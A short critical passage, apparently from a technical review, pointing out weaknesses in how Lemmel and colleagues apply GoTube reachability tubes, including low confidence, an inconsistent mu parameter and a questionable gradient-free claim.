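The tubes give a weak guarantee, since γ = 0.2 means only 80% confidence. Lemmel and colleagues give μ as 1.1 in one place and 1.0 in another, although GoTube's theorem requires μ > 1. They also describe GoTube as gradient-free, but the published algorithm needs derivatives to size its caps. These problems matter less here than in verification, because a wrong tube mainly makes the expert step in too early or too late.
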